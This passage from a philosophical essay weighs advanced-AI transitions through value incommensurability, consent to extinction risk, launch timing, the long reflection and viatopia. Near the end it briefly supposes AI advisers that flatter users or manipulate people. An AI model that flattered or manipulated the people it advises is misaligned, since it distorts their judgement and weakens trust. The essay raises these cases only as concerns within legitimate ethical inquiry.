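The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. If £10 and a book are worth exactly the same to someone, £10.01 is worth more to her than the book. Anyone who accepts the first three steps therefore has to accept that neither transition is better than the other and that they are not equal.

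The obvious objection to the first and third steps is that one transition may really be better, but we cannot tell which. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is an implausible explanation. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. She has all the relevant information, and she is the authority on what tastes better to her. In another of Chang's cases, a hiring committee studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Its members have positive evidence for that judgement, not just a lack of evidence for a different one.

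Neither case is very close to a choice between societies. Nobody has lived through either transition, and people who have never lost self-government may misjudge how much they would miss it, so ignorance is a much more serious possibility here than with tea. But it seems unlikely that learning more would always reveal an exact exchange rate between healthy life and control over one's laws.

Chang has a second version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. With a large enough health gain, the prosperous transition is better than the self-governing one, and with a small enough gain it is worse. If the two were exactly equal at some point in between, adding half a month to the gain would make the prosperous transition better and removing half a month would make it worse. Chang finds it implausible that a difference of one month could turn a worse society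 into a better one when the options differ so much in kind. If she is right, there is no point of exact equality, and some versions of the prosperous transition are neither better nor worse than the self-governing one, nor equal to it.

### A fourth relation

Many philosophers would now conclude that the transitions are incomparable. Chang thinks they are overlooking the possibility that two things are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

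Chang's argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one, Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just before Talentlessi, and so on back to Michelangelo. The same reasoning applies to the two transitions. The self-governing one could be weakened step by step until its parliament was a sham and its health gains had gone, and it would then be plainly worse than the prosperous one. If no single step can destroy comparability, the original pair is comparable too.

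This is less convincing than the small-improvement argument. Many small steps can add up to a large difference, and someone who believes in incomparability can say that it sets in gradually rather than at a particular step. Chang argues that her series does not depend on vagueness in this way, but several philosophers have rejected the argument.

Chang cares about the distinction because she thinks a choice is justified only if the options are comparable. A government could therefore be justified in choosing either of two options on a par, but not in choosing either of two incomparable ones. The economist Amartya Sen's less demanding rule allows any option that is not worse than any other, so a government that followed it could choose either transition whichever philosopher was right.

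### What can still be calculated

Part of the calculation survives. Let h be the healthy years that a transition adds to each life, let s be 1 if people govern themselves and 0 if they do not, and let w be the number of healthy years that self-government is worth. Then

V = h + w × s

The prosperous transition scores 20 and the self-governing one scores 10 + w. Suppose reasonable people could defend any w from 5 to 20. The self-governing transition then scores between 15 and 30, so neither transition is better at every reasonable weight. An extra month for the prosperous one doesn't change this. But if its health advantage grew from 10 years to more than 20, it would be better at every reasonable weight. If the advantage fell below 5 years, the self-governing transition would be better at every reasonable weight.

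A policy that added a healthy year without touching self-government would also be an improvement at any weight. This partial ranking resembles the one that imprecise probabilities gave, but more evidence about the future cannot narrow this range, because the example already assumes that all the facts are in. Only moral argument can. (In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that no range of values can represent parity, so she would not accept the model as an account of her own view.)

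Some people would also reject the range, because they think no number of healthy years is worth the loss of self-government. This view easily ranks the two transitions. Nebel calls such a ranking lexical, and notes that it too rules out a single numerical scale. But when outcomes are uncertain, someone who gives self-government absolute priority must refuse any medical advance that makes dictatorship even slightly more likely. Most people who say that no benefit could make up for losing freedom probably do not mean this.

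### Is the comparison only vague?

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks the comparison is vague rather than absent. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs, and "better than" may have borderline cases too. On this view, it is neither true nor false that the prosperous transition is better. The small-improvement argument cannot rule this out, because a borderline case can stay borderline after a small improvement.

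Broome also tries to show that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. He relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose there were a zone of incommensurable cases with a vague edge. At the edge, it would be false that B was better, and neither true nor false that A was. The principle implies that A is better in every such case, which makes the edge sharp. Since nobody believes in a sharp edge, Broome concludes that there is no such zone. Critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle, and it does seem too strong. If it is unsettled whether A is better than B or incommensurable with it, the fact that B is not better hardly shows that A is.

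Chang rejects the vagueness view because a hard case, unlike a borderline one, leaves a substantive question open after any stipulation. If a barber declares that anyone with fewer than 10,000 hairs is bald, nothing of substance is left to argue about. But if a parliament declared that self-government was worth exactly 12 healthy years, citizens could still ask whether the prosperous transition was better.

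Broome's reply shows that the small-improvement argument cannot prove that values are incommensurable, but it does not give the evaluator a number. If "better" is vague over the range from 5 to 20 years, she still has no reason to enter 12 instead of 9, and her total is as indefinite as the pluralist's. The practical difference between Broome's view and Chang's is in what a legislature does when it picks a figure. If Broome is right, it is making a vague word precise, as when it sets the age of adulthood, whereas if Chang is right, it is committing the society to one kind of life over another.

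### Exploitation, everyday trades and weights

People with incomplete rankings can also make a series of trades that leaves them worse off, as the discussion of imprecise probabilities showed. A country might give up self-government and 11 extra healthy years for the prosperous transition, then give up the transition for self-government and only 10 extra years. Neither swap is worse at every reasonable weight, so each is permissible by itself, but together they leave everyone with one less healthy year.

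One answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a person who keeps changing careers has misunderstood what makes a career worth having, since success takes commitment. Self-government is similar, because a people that gives it up and takes it back every few years hardly has it. The objection therefore gives a society with plural values good reason to keep to its decisions, but it does not show that a complete ranking exists. Where a choice leads to lock-in, the second swap is not possible.

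A more practical reply is that people trade these goods against each other all the time. They accept seat-belt laws for safety and take jobs with bossy employers for money. This reply works against anyone who says that liberty and health can never be compared. As Chang points out, it is often easy to compare an excellent example of one good with a poor example of another. Few people, for example, would turn down 20 years of healthy life to keep the right to vote for the local coroner.

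Everyday trades are weaker evidence for a precise exchange rate between values. Someone who would give up a freedom for 25 healthy years but not for 3 has shown only that she values it at somewhere between 3 and 25 healthy years. Small trades may also be a poor guide to large ones. A person who sells one hour of her day for £20 has not agreed to sell every hour at that price, and a society that gives up a little control over its affairs has not shown what it would accept in exchange for the last of that control.

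Raz adds that refusing to trade a good can be part of what it means to have it. Most people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that someone who sees a spouse's companionship as exchangeable for money is not capable of that kind of companionship. He does not think that companionship is worth more than money, or that a person who accepts the offer is irrational. Citizenship may work the same way, which would explain why many people find selling a vote shameful even when the buyer pays well. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on the conventions a person has joined. That seems true, but a transition could abolish those conventions, and an evaluator would have to consider that loss.

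A final reply treats the dispute as moral uncertainty. Someone unsure whether health or liberty matters more can weight each view by her confidence in it and average the results. MacAskill does something like this in a draft estimate that allows for uncertainty between moral views, where he gives bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness.

Suppose a minister has 60 percent confidence in a theory centred on welfare and 40 percent in one centred on liberty. (The scores are invented.)

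| | Prosperous | Self-governing |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory | 100 | 60 |
| Liberty theory | 20 | 100 |
| Weighted average | 68 | 76 |
| Weighted average with the liberty theory's scores halved | 64 | 56 |

The self-governing transition comes out ahead, but not if we halve the liberty theory's scores. The units of those scores are arbitrary, and halving them doesn't change how the theory ranks the options. The minister therefore needs a rate for converting scores between the theories, which is very close to the rate between health and liberty that the pluralist said was missing.

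The method also misdescribes the pluralist as torn between two theories. She may be quite sure of a single theory, on which both goods matter and there is no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Weights can still help someone who is only partly convinced of pluralism. Suppose the minister has 60 percent confidence in the welfare theory, which puts the prosperous transition 40 units ahead, and 40 percent in pluralism, which allows any difference from 50 units behind to 50 ahead. The weighted difference lies between +4 and +44, so the prosperous transition is better. Once his confidence in pluralism passes about 44 percent, the range includes zero and the weights no longer settle which transition is better. This again assumes that both theories use the same units.

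### Asking eight billion people

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi driver who asks the family in his car whether he should try to jump the gap in a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström contrasts the driver, who asked his passengers, with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

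The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a report published the year after the test, they judged this very unlikely but called for further work. When the test went ahead, the people in charge did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He says this deserves very serious weight, but he does not base his case on it or call the risk forbidden on that ground alone. The appeal to consent is attractive partly because it does not need a precise figure. Patients, for example, have the right to refuse an operation even if the surgeon's estimate of the risk is perfect.

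Extending this right from medicine to technology is difficult, as Häggström acknowledges. If everyone has a veto, nobody can carry out a project that affects many people. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of objecting to a launch, about 8,000 people would object. Without a veto, individuals cannot opt out, and Häggström follows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in holding that it is then wrong to speak of informed consent. He concludes that the medical concept doesn't suit decisions of this size. He asks instead for democratic consent from the whole population, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He would ask for this even if extinction were impossible, because success would also transform work and the rest of society.

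In his reply to Bostrom the following year, Häggström again uses the phrase "informed consent", but he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He says that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he might find "a bit much".

Majority consent needs a different defence from individual consent. A patient's agreement matters because it is her body, but a majority's decision also binds people who voted against it, some of whom may die as a result. Letting the majority decide can be justified only if everyone must live under one decision and a fair vote is the least objectionable way to reach it. It also matters who is in the majority, since the old and the sick gain most from an early launch and children could not vote.

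### A risk to everyone or the death of many

Another objection starts from a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could, more generally, stand for the "expected fraction of the human population that dies" at launch. As a commenter on the online version noticed, Bostrom's first model therefore gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that all eight billion people die and to the certain death of 97 percent of them. In the first case there is a 3 percent chance that eight billion people live another 1,400 years, and in the second 240 million people are certain to live that long. Both come to 336 billion expected life-years, against 320 billion with no launch.

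The commenter argues that the first deal is worse than the second, though he expects almost everyone to find the second abhorrent. Under the second deal, the survivors can have children and carry on much of what we value, but under the first there is a 97 percent chance that nobody is left. He concludes that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the second.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it leaves out much that matters, including how benefits are distributed. But the objection also applies to his more careful models at lower levels of risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the model with no discounting recommends a launch when it is still 32 percent. That scores the same as a launch certain to kill about 2.6 billion people. Here are the two deals at a risk of 10 percent,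 close to the result in the worked case earlier:

| | 10% chance that everyone dies | 10% of people certain to die, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 800 million |
| People exposed to the risk | Everyone | Everyone |
| People killed | Nobody or everybody | 800 million |
| Chance that humanity survives | 90% | 100% |

A count of expected life-years reflects only the first three rows, which are the same for both deals. The table also separates two kinds of complaint. Under both deals, every person can complain beforehand that someone is imposing a 10 percent risk of death on her, and that complaint remains valid if she survives. The second complaint is about suffering the harm itself. Under the first deal, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody has this complaint and a 10 percent chance that everybody does. Under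 the second, 800 million people are certain to have it, while the others benefit from an arrangement that required those deaths.

Bostrom made versions of both points when he said that some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue. The second point weakens the commenter's inference. If people are horrified mainly by the deliberate killing, and not by the number of survivors, their horror need not extend to the gamble. But "allowing progress to continue" describes a government that declines to ban AI better than it describes a company that launches a system knowing the danger.

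For most dangerous products, the law can wait for the harm and then make the manufacturer pay. After extinction, there would be nobody left to sue or compensate. The only complaint anyone could enforce against a gamble that risks extinction is therefore the one about the imposed risk, and it would have to be enforced before the launch.

### The defence of calculation

Defenders of expected-value reasoning can answer that waiting also kills people without their consent. About 62 million people die each year, and nobody asks them whether they would rather risk an early launch. Even a worldwide vote for delay would impose it on dying people who wanted to take the risk. This is a good argument against requiring permission only for the launch, but it doesn't show that permission is unnecessary. Even in Bostrom's own comparison with heart surgery, the surgeon has to ask the patient. The argument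 supports a decision procedure that treats launching and waiting alike, which a fair vote could do but a company's board could not.

The objection that requiring unanimity would forbid everything is sound, but Häggström has already conceded it. Such a requirement would also forbid a worldwide pause, because somebody would certainly object.

A third answer is that a model can include consent as a constraint. The analyst first removes every option that lacks majority support, then picks the one with the highest expected value among those left. This avoids treating each violation as a harm that a larger benefit could outweigh. It also shows how much expected value is lost by requiring consent. In the worked case from Bostrom's model, if a legitimate decision took until year 15, waiting for it would reduce each person's expected remaining life by about 100 years, though the extra safety work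 done in the meantime would also make extinction much less likely. Voters would want to know both effects, so defenders of consent have good reason to want the calculation done.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. The limit has to cover all releases by all developers together, and somebody would have to divide it among them.

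The model cannot determine how large a majority is enough, who may vote, or whether a vote is needed. *Better Futures* leaves open whether a great future requires a fair process. But MacAskill adds that people who reject outcome-based ethics will probably still need some notion of a better or worse future, if only to say that a trillion tortured people would be worse than a billion somewhat unhappy ones. That seems right, and it limits the argument from consent, because even if a fair procedure settles who decides, the voters still need reasons to choose one future over another.

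### What the public has said

Häggström believes that the public would refuse. He writes that polls suggest a "silent majority", at least in the West, in favour of slowing the race to superintelligence. He cites press reports on American opinion from 2023 and British opinion from 2025. Both polls are old by the standards of this technology, and Westerners are a small part of the world population whose agreement he asks for.

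Wanting to slow down is also different from refusing a particular gamble. A pollster who wanted to know whether people would accept the risk would have to state the chance of catastrophe, the benefit if all goes well, and what happens to people in the meantime if nobody launches. The wording would probably matter a great deal, because comparing the risk to Russian roulette invites a different answer than comparing it to heart surgery, even when the odds are the same.

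Bostrom gives several reasons why people's answers might not match their interests. They may be wrong about how dangerous AI is, or say what sounds respectable. An old man may prefer a later launch for his grandchild's sake, and other people may care about generations not yet born. All of these distort a measurement of people's interests, but only the first two are problems for a defender of consent, because a man who understands the odds and refuses for his grandchild's sake has still given a valid answer.

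## Judging a society by its ability to steer

A fair vote can settle who decides about advanced AI, but voters may still choose badly, and their grandchildren may want to undo the choice. Some writers therefore judge a transition by the condition it leaves society in. They argue that nobody knows which outcome is best, so the top priority is for people to emerge wise enough to notice their mistakes and free enough to correct them.

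### Power without wisdom

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. He dates the problem from the first atomic bomb, when the danger people posed to themselves began to exceed the danger from natural causes such as asteroids. He puts the existential risk at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for this one. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 48 percent chance of lasting four centuries and a 16 percent chance of lasting ten.

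Ord thinks humanity lacks maturity, coordination and foresight. He doesn't define these precisely, but his examples make them fairly clear. Maturity is mostly patience and prudence. In an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he told Andy Fitch that a more mature humanity would put as much talent into governing new technologies as into developing them. Coordination means acting together across countries and generations. Foresight has to replace trial and error, because no one would survive an extinction to learn from it.

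Clever, well-meaning leaders can lack all of this. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both tried hard to avoid war. But a Soviet general shot down an American spy plane against Khrushchev's explicit orders. Kennedy had already agreed to attack Cuba if that happened, but he changed his mind. American leaders assumed that the Soviets would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island had more than 90 nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

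Ord thinks moral understanding has improved dramatically over the last three thousand years. His claim requires only that power has grown faster than wisdom, which is easy to believe given that a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War.

### The long reflection

Ord's plan for humanity has three phases. In the first, people reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. In the second, the long reflection, they debate what is worth aiming for before doing anything drastic and irreversible. The debate would cover whether people should redesign their bodies, how to govern other planets, and whether humanity should share one way of life or allow many. Anyone could take part, and people who preferred to do other things could do so. In the third phase, people act on what they have learned.

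Estimates of how long this would take range from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill, who helped develop the idea, has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is 1/100,000 of the billion years a civilisation might last. He points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, and we may be making mistakes just as bad.

Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that humanity would have to make many of the irreversible choices before the long reflection could begin. Removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, but whether to have one is a question the reflection should decide. MacAskill's suggestion that the participants might have enhanced intellects raises the same difficulty. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* adds that reducing risk and keeping moral options open conflict at every point,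 so it may be a mistake to treat them as successive stages. Ord has since conceded that putting all the safety work first is a simplification, though he still thinks people should deal with urgent dangers before they settle down to reflect.

Stocker also doubts that anyone would wait ten thousand years, which is about 500 generations. Whoever stopped waiting and settled the galaxy first might gain enormously. If everyone expects somebody to do this, each has a reason to do it sooner.

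### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, his name for a halfway state that puts society on course for a near-best future. He explains in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that the name means "by way of this place". A society can aim for such a state before it knows which final future is best, just as a teenager who has no idea what career she wants can still see that a good education will help.

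The political philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His provisional list is:

- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- enough cooperation to prevent war and other destructive competition
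- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society could have all of these and still drift into a bad future, so he adds conditions that would help it to steer:

- a wide variety of futures remain possible
- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values
- better arguments tend to win collective debates over time
- decision-making helps people to achieve what they value as fully as possible
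- these arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them

The last condition is in tension with the first, because arrangements that are hard to overturn close off some futures, including those in which people discover that the arrangements were a mistake and replace them. MacAskill says that the list only illustrates what viatopia might look like, but anyone proposing a serious version would have to specify how hard the arrangements should be to change.

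MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have generally found these designs repellent, from Plato's *Republic* onwards. Piecemeal reformers, whom the philosopher Karl Popper defended, ignore the distant future and solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees much to like in this second approach, but he thinks the transition will bring many huge problems at once. He argues that reformers will therefore need a way to choose between, say, speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to improve security.

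A piecemeal reformer could answer that war and catastrophic risk are already urgent problems, so she shares most of the list. The two approaches differ when a quick solution is hard to reverse. Suppose a country's courts have a ten-year backlog and an AI system could clear it in a month. The reformer would consider the problem solved, but MacAskill would also have to ask whether anyone would still be able to take the courts back from the system a generation later.

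### Directions instead of a total

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also avoid naming a destination. They ask how the approach of superintelligence should change the policies that people with different values already favour. In their notation, someone who now gives economic equality an emphasis of X should give it an emphasis of f(X) in the special circumstances Y. Suppose f adds 10 points on a 100-point scale. Someone at 20 should then move to 30, and someone at 60 should move to 70. The two still disagree about equality, but both can vote for a change in the same direction. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call this a vector field, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point.

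They group their directions under four headings:

| Heading | Where policy should move | Why AI strengthens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Timely progress, more safety work, less turmoil, and a way to stabilise the world in an emergency | Both the gains and the dangers are unusually large |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone, and no needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power | Everyone bears the risk, and great wealth makes generosity cheap |
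| Population | Protection for digital minds, and coordinated decisions about creating them | Such minds may be easy to copy, and their suffering hard to see |
| Process | More wisdom and technical understanding, faster decisions, and norms that can adapt | Events may be fast and unfamiliar |

The second row draws on the concern for consent. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a launch, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits. No one could compensate her after a catastrophe, so she has to get her share if things go well. The cost could be small relative to a much larger economy. Paying 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would take about $300 trillion, or 5 percent of a world economy of $6,000 trillion. An economy of that size would be about 75 times as large as the one in 2017, which is a little over six doublings.

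The third row matters for democracy because if digital minds can vote and copy themselves, a rich faction could buy an election by paying for copies. To prevent this, a country would have to deny some persons an equal vote or restrict the creation of digital minds.

The list excludes changes that suit each party individually but that no party would want everyone to make. For example, AI might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want both to attack.

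This approach lets people with different values agree on a good deal without a common scale, but it doesn't determine how far to go. Faster progress and more safety work both fall under the first heading, and the approach provides no way to trade one against the other when they conflict. Bostrom's later launch model can be used to work out how long to wait, but only by leaving out almost everything under the other three headings.

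### What wisdom, values and institutions each do

In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill every man in the rebel city of Mytilene. The next day it reversed the decision and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time to cancel the order. The citizens needed enough wisdom to see that they might have made a mistake, and an institution that let them vote again. But they didn't use that institution to free the city's slaves, because few of them saw anything wrong with slavery.

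Wisdom helps a society choose its aims and notice its errors. Bostrom and colleagues define it as "the ability to reliably get the most important things at least approximately right". They say it includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge and being willing to change one's mind about fundamental things. A government could have excellent engineers and still lack wisdom if nobody asked whether it was pursuing the right project.

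Values determine what people use power for, and sometimes even a weak value is enough to change what they do. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers who want cheap meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor country she allows factory farming. As the country gets richer, the cost of a ban becomes trivial, and eventually her slight concern for animals leads her to impose one. If she did not care about animals at all, she would not ban it however rich the country became. They conclude that in a very rich future, making sure that the powerful have some generosity may matter more than raising the average level of generosity.

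Institutions let a society repeat good decisions and reverse bad ones. A careful regulator may insist on testing a dangerous system, but a rule requiring the test can remain after she retires. Appeals, elections and published corrections let people undo mistakes without a revolution. Ord told Fitch that humanity would gain wisdom, prudence and patience through new institutions. He suggests seats in parliaments to represent future generations, who cannot vote on risks they will bear.

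Wisdom, good values and capable institutions each do little good without the others. If a society has cruel values, capable institutions make it more efficient at cruelty. The benefits of a wise ruler are only temporary without institutions.

### Whether AI wears institutions down

AI may weaken institutions just when people most need them. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the press. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, as distinct from an organisation such as a hospital. People maintain these norms through everyday dealings with each other and adapt them slowly. For example, the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to defeat polio, turned to preventing birth defects after a polio vaccine succeeded.

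Hartzog and Silbey describe three kinds of damage. When people hand skilled work to machines, their skills decay and they stop passing them on. When they automate decisions, they remove the points where somebody might have stopped to object. And when they deal with machines instead of each other, they lose the trust and common purpose that an institution depends on. Hartzog and Silbey believe this happens even when people use AI as its makers intend.

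Andrew Perlman, the dean of a law school, replied that AI should be compared with institutions as they actually are. Many people with legal problems cannot afford a lawyer, so their alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help. He recommends weighing the harms and benefits of each use separately. He also disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had been "exceptionally helpful" in drafting the reply. Paul Horwitz (2026), reviewing the exchange for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, thinks AI is accelerating a decline that began earlier, since trust in institutions had already been falling for years.

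Perlman is right that some uses of AI are plainly good, and "destroy" seems too strong for a tool that helps a tenant answer an eviction notice. But he mostly compares the services people receive now. A court could use AI to decide twice as many cases while training no young lawyers to become judges who would notice the AI's errors. The court would seem to improve every year until it faced a problem its software couldn't handle. Judging a society by its ability to steer means counting this loss of human expertise, even if the effects don't show for decades.

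### A regime that might never end

The economist Robin Hanson makes the opposite objection to the long reflection, that it would give institutions too much power. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. Stopping all such change for centuries would take a far more intrusive world government than stopping a few dangers such as nuclear war. People would grow used to a static world and come to think it right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the regime might last forever.

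Ord calls this a straw man. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by the writer Wei Dai, he says neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed to halt all change. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people knew the risk was low or unavoidable. Ord wants no formal structure for the debate, since philosophy has gone without one for three thousand years. In his book he favours the bare minimum of binding international rules.

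The reply answers the objection that the world would become static, but not the objection that the bans would need a regime to enforce them. Even a short list of forbidden technologies needs inspectors, and they would have to continue their work for as long as anyone could build superintelligence. Ord would like the ban to last thousands of years. The power to inspect every large computer on Earth would be useful for many other purposes, and the officials who held it might be reluctant to give it up.

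Rules that expire unless governments renew them would help, but the voting rule matters. A minority can prolong the regime forever if ending it requires consensus, or end it in the first year if renewing it does. A simple majority avoids both problems but leaves the decision to whichever side can win a single round of voting.

### Reflection that goes astray

Dai thinks "reflection" is the wrong word because it suggests that people merely need more time. He thinks they have deeper flaws: they are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, they compete for status while claiming to pursue the good, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. He expects a very long process of correction that may fail. Unlike Ord, he does not think humanity can make itself secure first, since people with these flaws might end the process early out of overconfidence.

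The process might also change the values it was meant to clarify. A commenter on Dai's post argues that the conclusions people reach by reflecting depend on the path they take. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may understand both differently from someone who does the reverse, because each book affects how a reader judges the next. People who reflect in slightly different ways could therefore end up disagreeing fiercely. The commenter compares a person's judgement about unfamiliar futures to that of a schoolchild who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years and hates the job within a month.

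It is hard to say what would count as reflection going astray. The same commenter compares reflection to factorising a huge number, where an honest search can miss the answer and a hypnotist can convince someone of a false one. Another replies that a number has factors whether or not anyone finds them, but questions about human values may have no answer independent of the process of reflection. On that view, people partly create their values by choosing how to reflect.

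Checking how views change seems a more promising safeguard than checking where they end up, for example by rejecting any future that people in 2026 would hate. The commenter who raised that idea admits that earlier civilisations that did the same would have locked in the obedience of wives to husbands. To check how views changed, historians can ask whether people gave up a belief after open argument or because somebody controlled what they read, without first knowing which belief is true. It is also safer not to pursue any one set of values to its limit, and to begin with changes that almost nobody opposes, such as ending poverty.

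### Leaving it to markets

A defender of markets could say that nobody needs to organise any of this. Prices bring together information that no planner has, and companies that make mistakes lose money. On this view, governments should prevent monopolies in AI, tax activities that harm others, and let the future emerge. This is a kind of steering, because it corrects errors without assuming a destination.

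Economic theory offers less support than people often suppose for relying on markets to steer a society. The first welfare theorem shows that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A world in which one person owns nearly everything and eight billion live in misery can meet that condition. The second theorem shows that, with some further assumptions, markets can reach any efficient outcome if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Whoever chooses the redistribution then largely determines which outcome the society reaches.

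AI could make the initial distribution of wealth more important. Bostrom and colleagues note that people's incomes from capital have always been less equal than their wages, and AI that replaces labour would shift income towards capital. Markets respond to what people can pay, so most people would have less influence on what the economy produces. Future generations cannot bid at all. Markets are very good at correcting a company that makes bad shoes, but they don't correct a bad distribution of wealth in the same way.

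### Wise machines

Perhaps AI could supply wisdom where people lack it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that people will leave more and more decisions to AI advisers, so the character of these systems could affect how a whole society reasons. A flattering adviser could distort the judgement of a great many people. He would prefer one that helps a person facing a moral dilemma reflect on her own values, without telling her, for example, that Kant was right.

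*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (2024), an entry in an essay competition, recommends more restraint. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has one component that picks out promising moves by intuition and another that works through their consequences. The first is closer to wisdom, but it cannot explain its choices. Because people cannot check an intuition as they can check an argument, the author would build early advanced AI to reason in steps that others can follow, like the philosopher Peter Singer rather than the Dalai Lama. Humans would keep the overall moral judgement.

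The argument depends on that definition. Bostrom and colleagues include well-calibrated beliefs in their description of wisdom, and people can test an adviser's calibration by comparing forecasts with what happens. But nobody can test advice about the next thousand years this way, so the author's caution about such advice seems right.

MacAskill also considers whether an AI system should have any vision of the good, and finds the case against it strong. A system with no goals can't have bad ones, and if it began to manipulate people, they would know at once that something was wrong. But AI systems learn from text by people who have goals, so a system meant to have none may pick one up anyway, and it may be worse than the one its makers would have chosen. Training a system to obey any order might also give it the character of someone who obeys any order. MacAskill thinks only experiments can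 settle whether systems with or without a vision of the good are safer.

### What an open option is worth

Keeping options open sounds like an alternative to calculation, but it is possible to put a price on it. Suppose a society has to choose between two long-term plans, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. The better plan is worth 100 units and the worse one 20. (All the figures are invented.) Choosing now has an expected value of 60. The society can also spend 5 units on a period of reflection and choose afterwards. If q is the probability that it then picks the better plan, waiting is worth

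100q + 20(1 − q) − 5 = 15 + 80q

The later choice is worth more than 60 if q is above about 56 percent, so reflection only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. If q is 80 percent, the later choice is worth 84 before subtracting any loss from waiting, so the society should be willing to give up as much as 24 units to keep both plans open.

Hanson's warning can go into the same sum. Let r be the probability that the regime set up for the reflection never ends, and suppose that a permanent regime is worth only 10 units. Waiting is then worth

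(1 − r)(20 + 80q) + 10r − 5

| Chance of picking the better plan | Regime always ends | 10% chance it never ends | 30% chance it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79 | 71.6 | 56.8 |
| 60% | 63 | 57.2 | 45.6 |

Choosing now is still worth 60. If reflection leads to the right choice 80 percent of the time, waiting is better unless the chance of a permanent regime exceeds about 26 percent. If people's values drift and reflection leads to the right choice only 60 percent of the time, that limit falls to about 5 percent. The two objections reinforce each other because people should accept less risk of a permanent regime when they learn less from waiting.

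The option is also worthless to people who are sure enough of their plan. Suppose they are 90 percent confident in the first plan, which makes choosing it now worth 92 units. If a reflection that is right 80 percent of the time then favoured the second plan, they would still be 69 percent confident in the first and would choose it anyway. They would lose 5 units by reflecting, and no result could change their choice. This is why MacAskill relies so heavily on the record of failed utopias to convince people that their favourite plan is much less certain than it feels.

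In this example, steering is a means of raising expected value. It is also a means under MacAskill's definition, since a society is a viatopia only if it is on track for a near-best future. Nobody knows the real values of q and r, so in practice "avoid irreversible choices while you can still learn" has to work as a rule of thumb. It will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a rival will make the choice if you don't.

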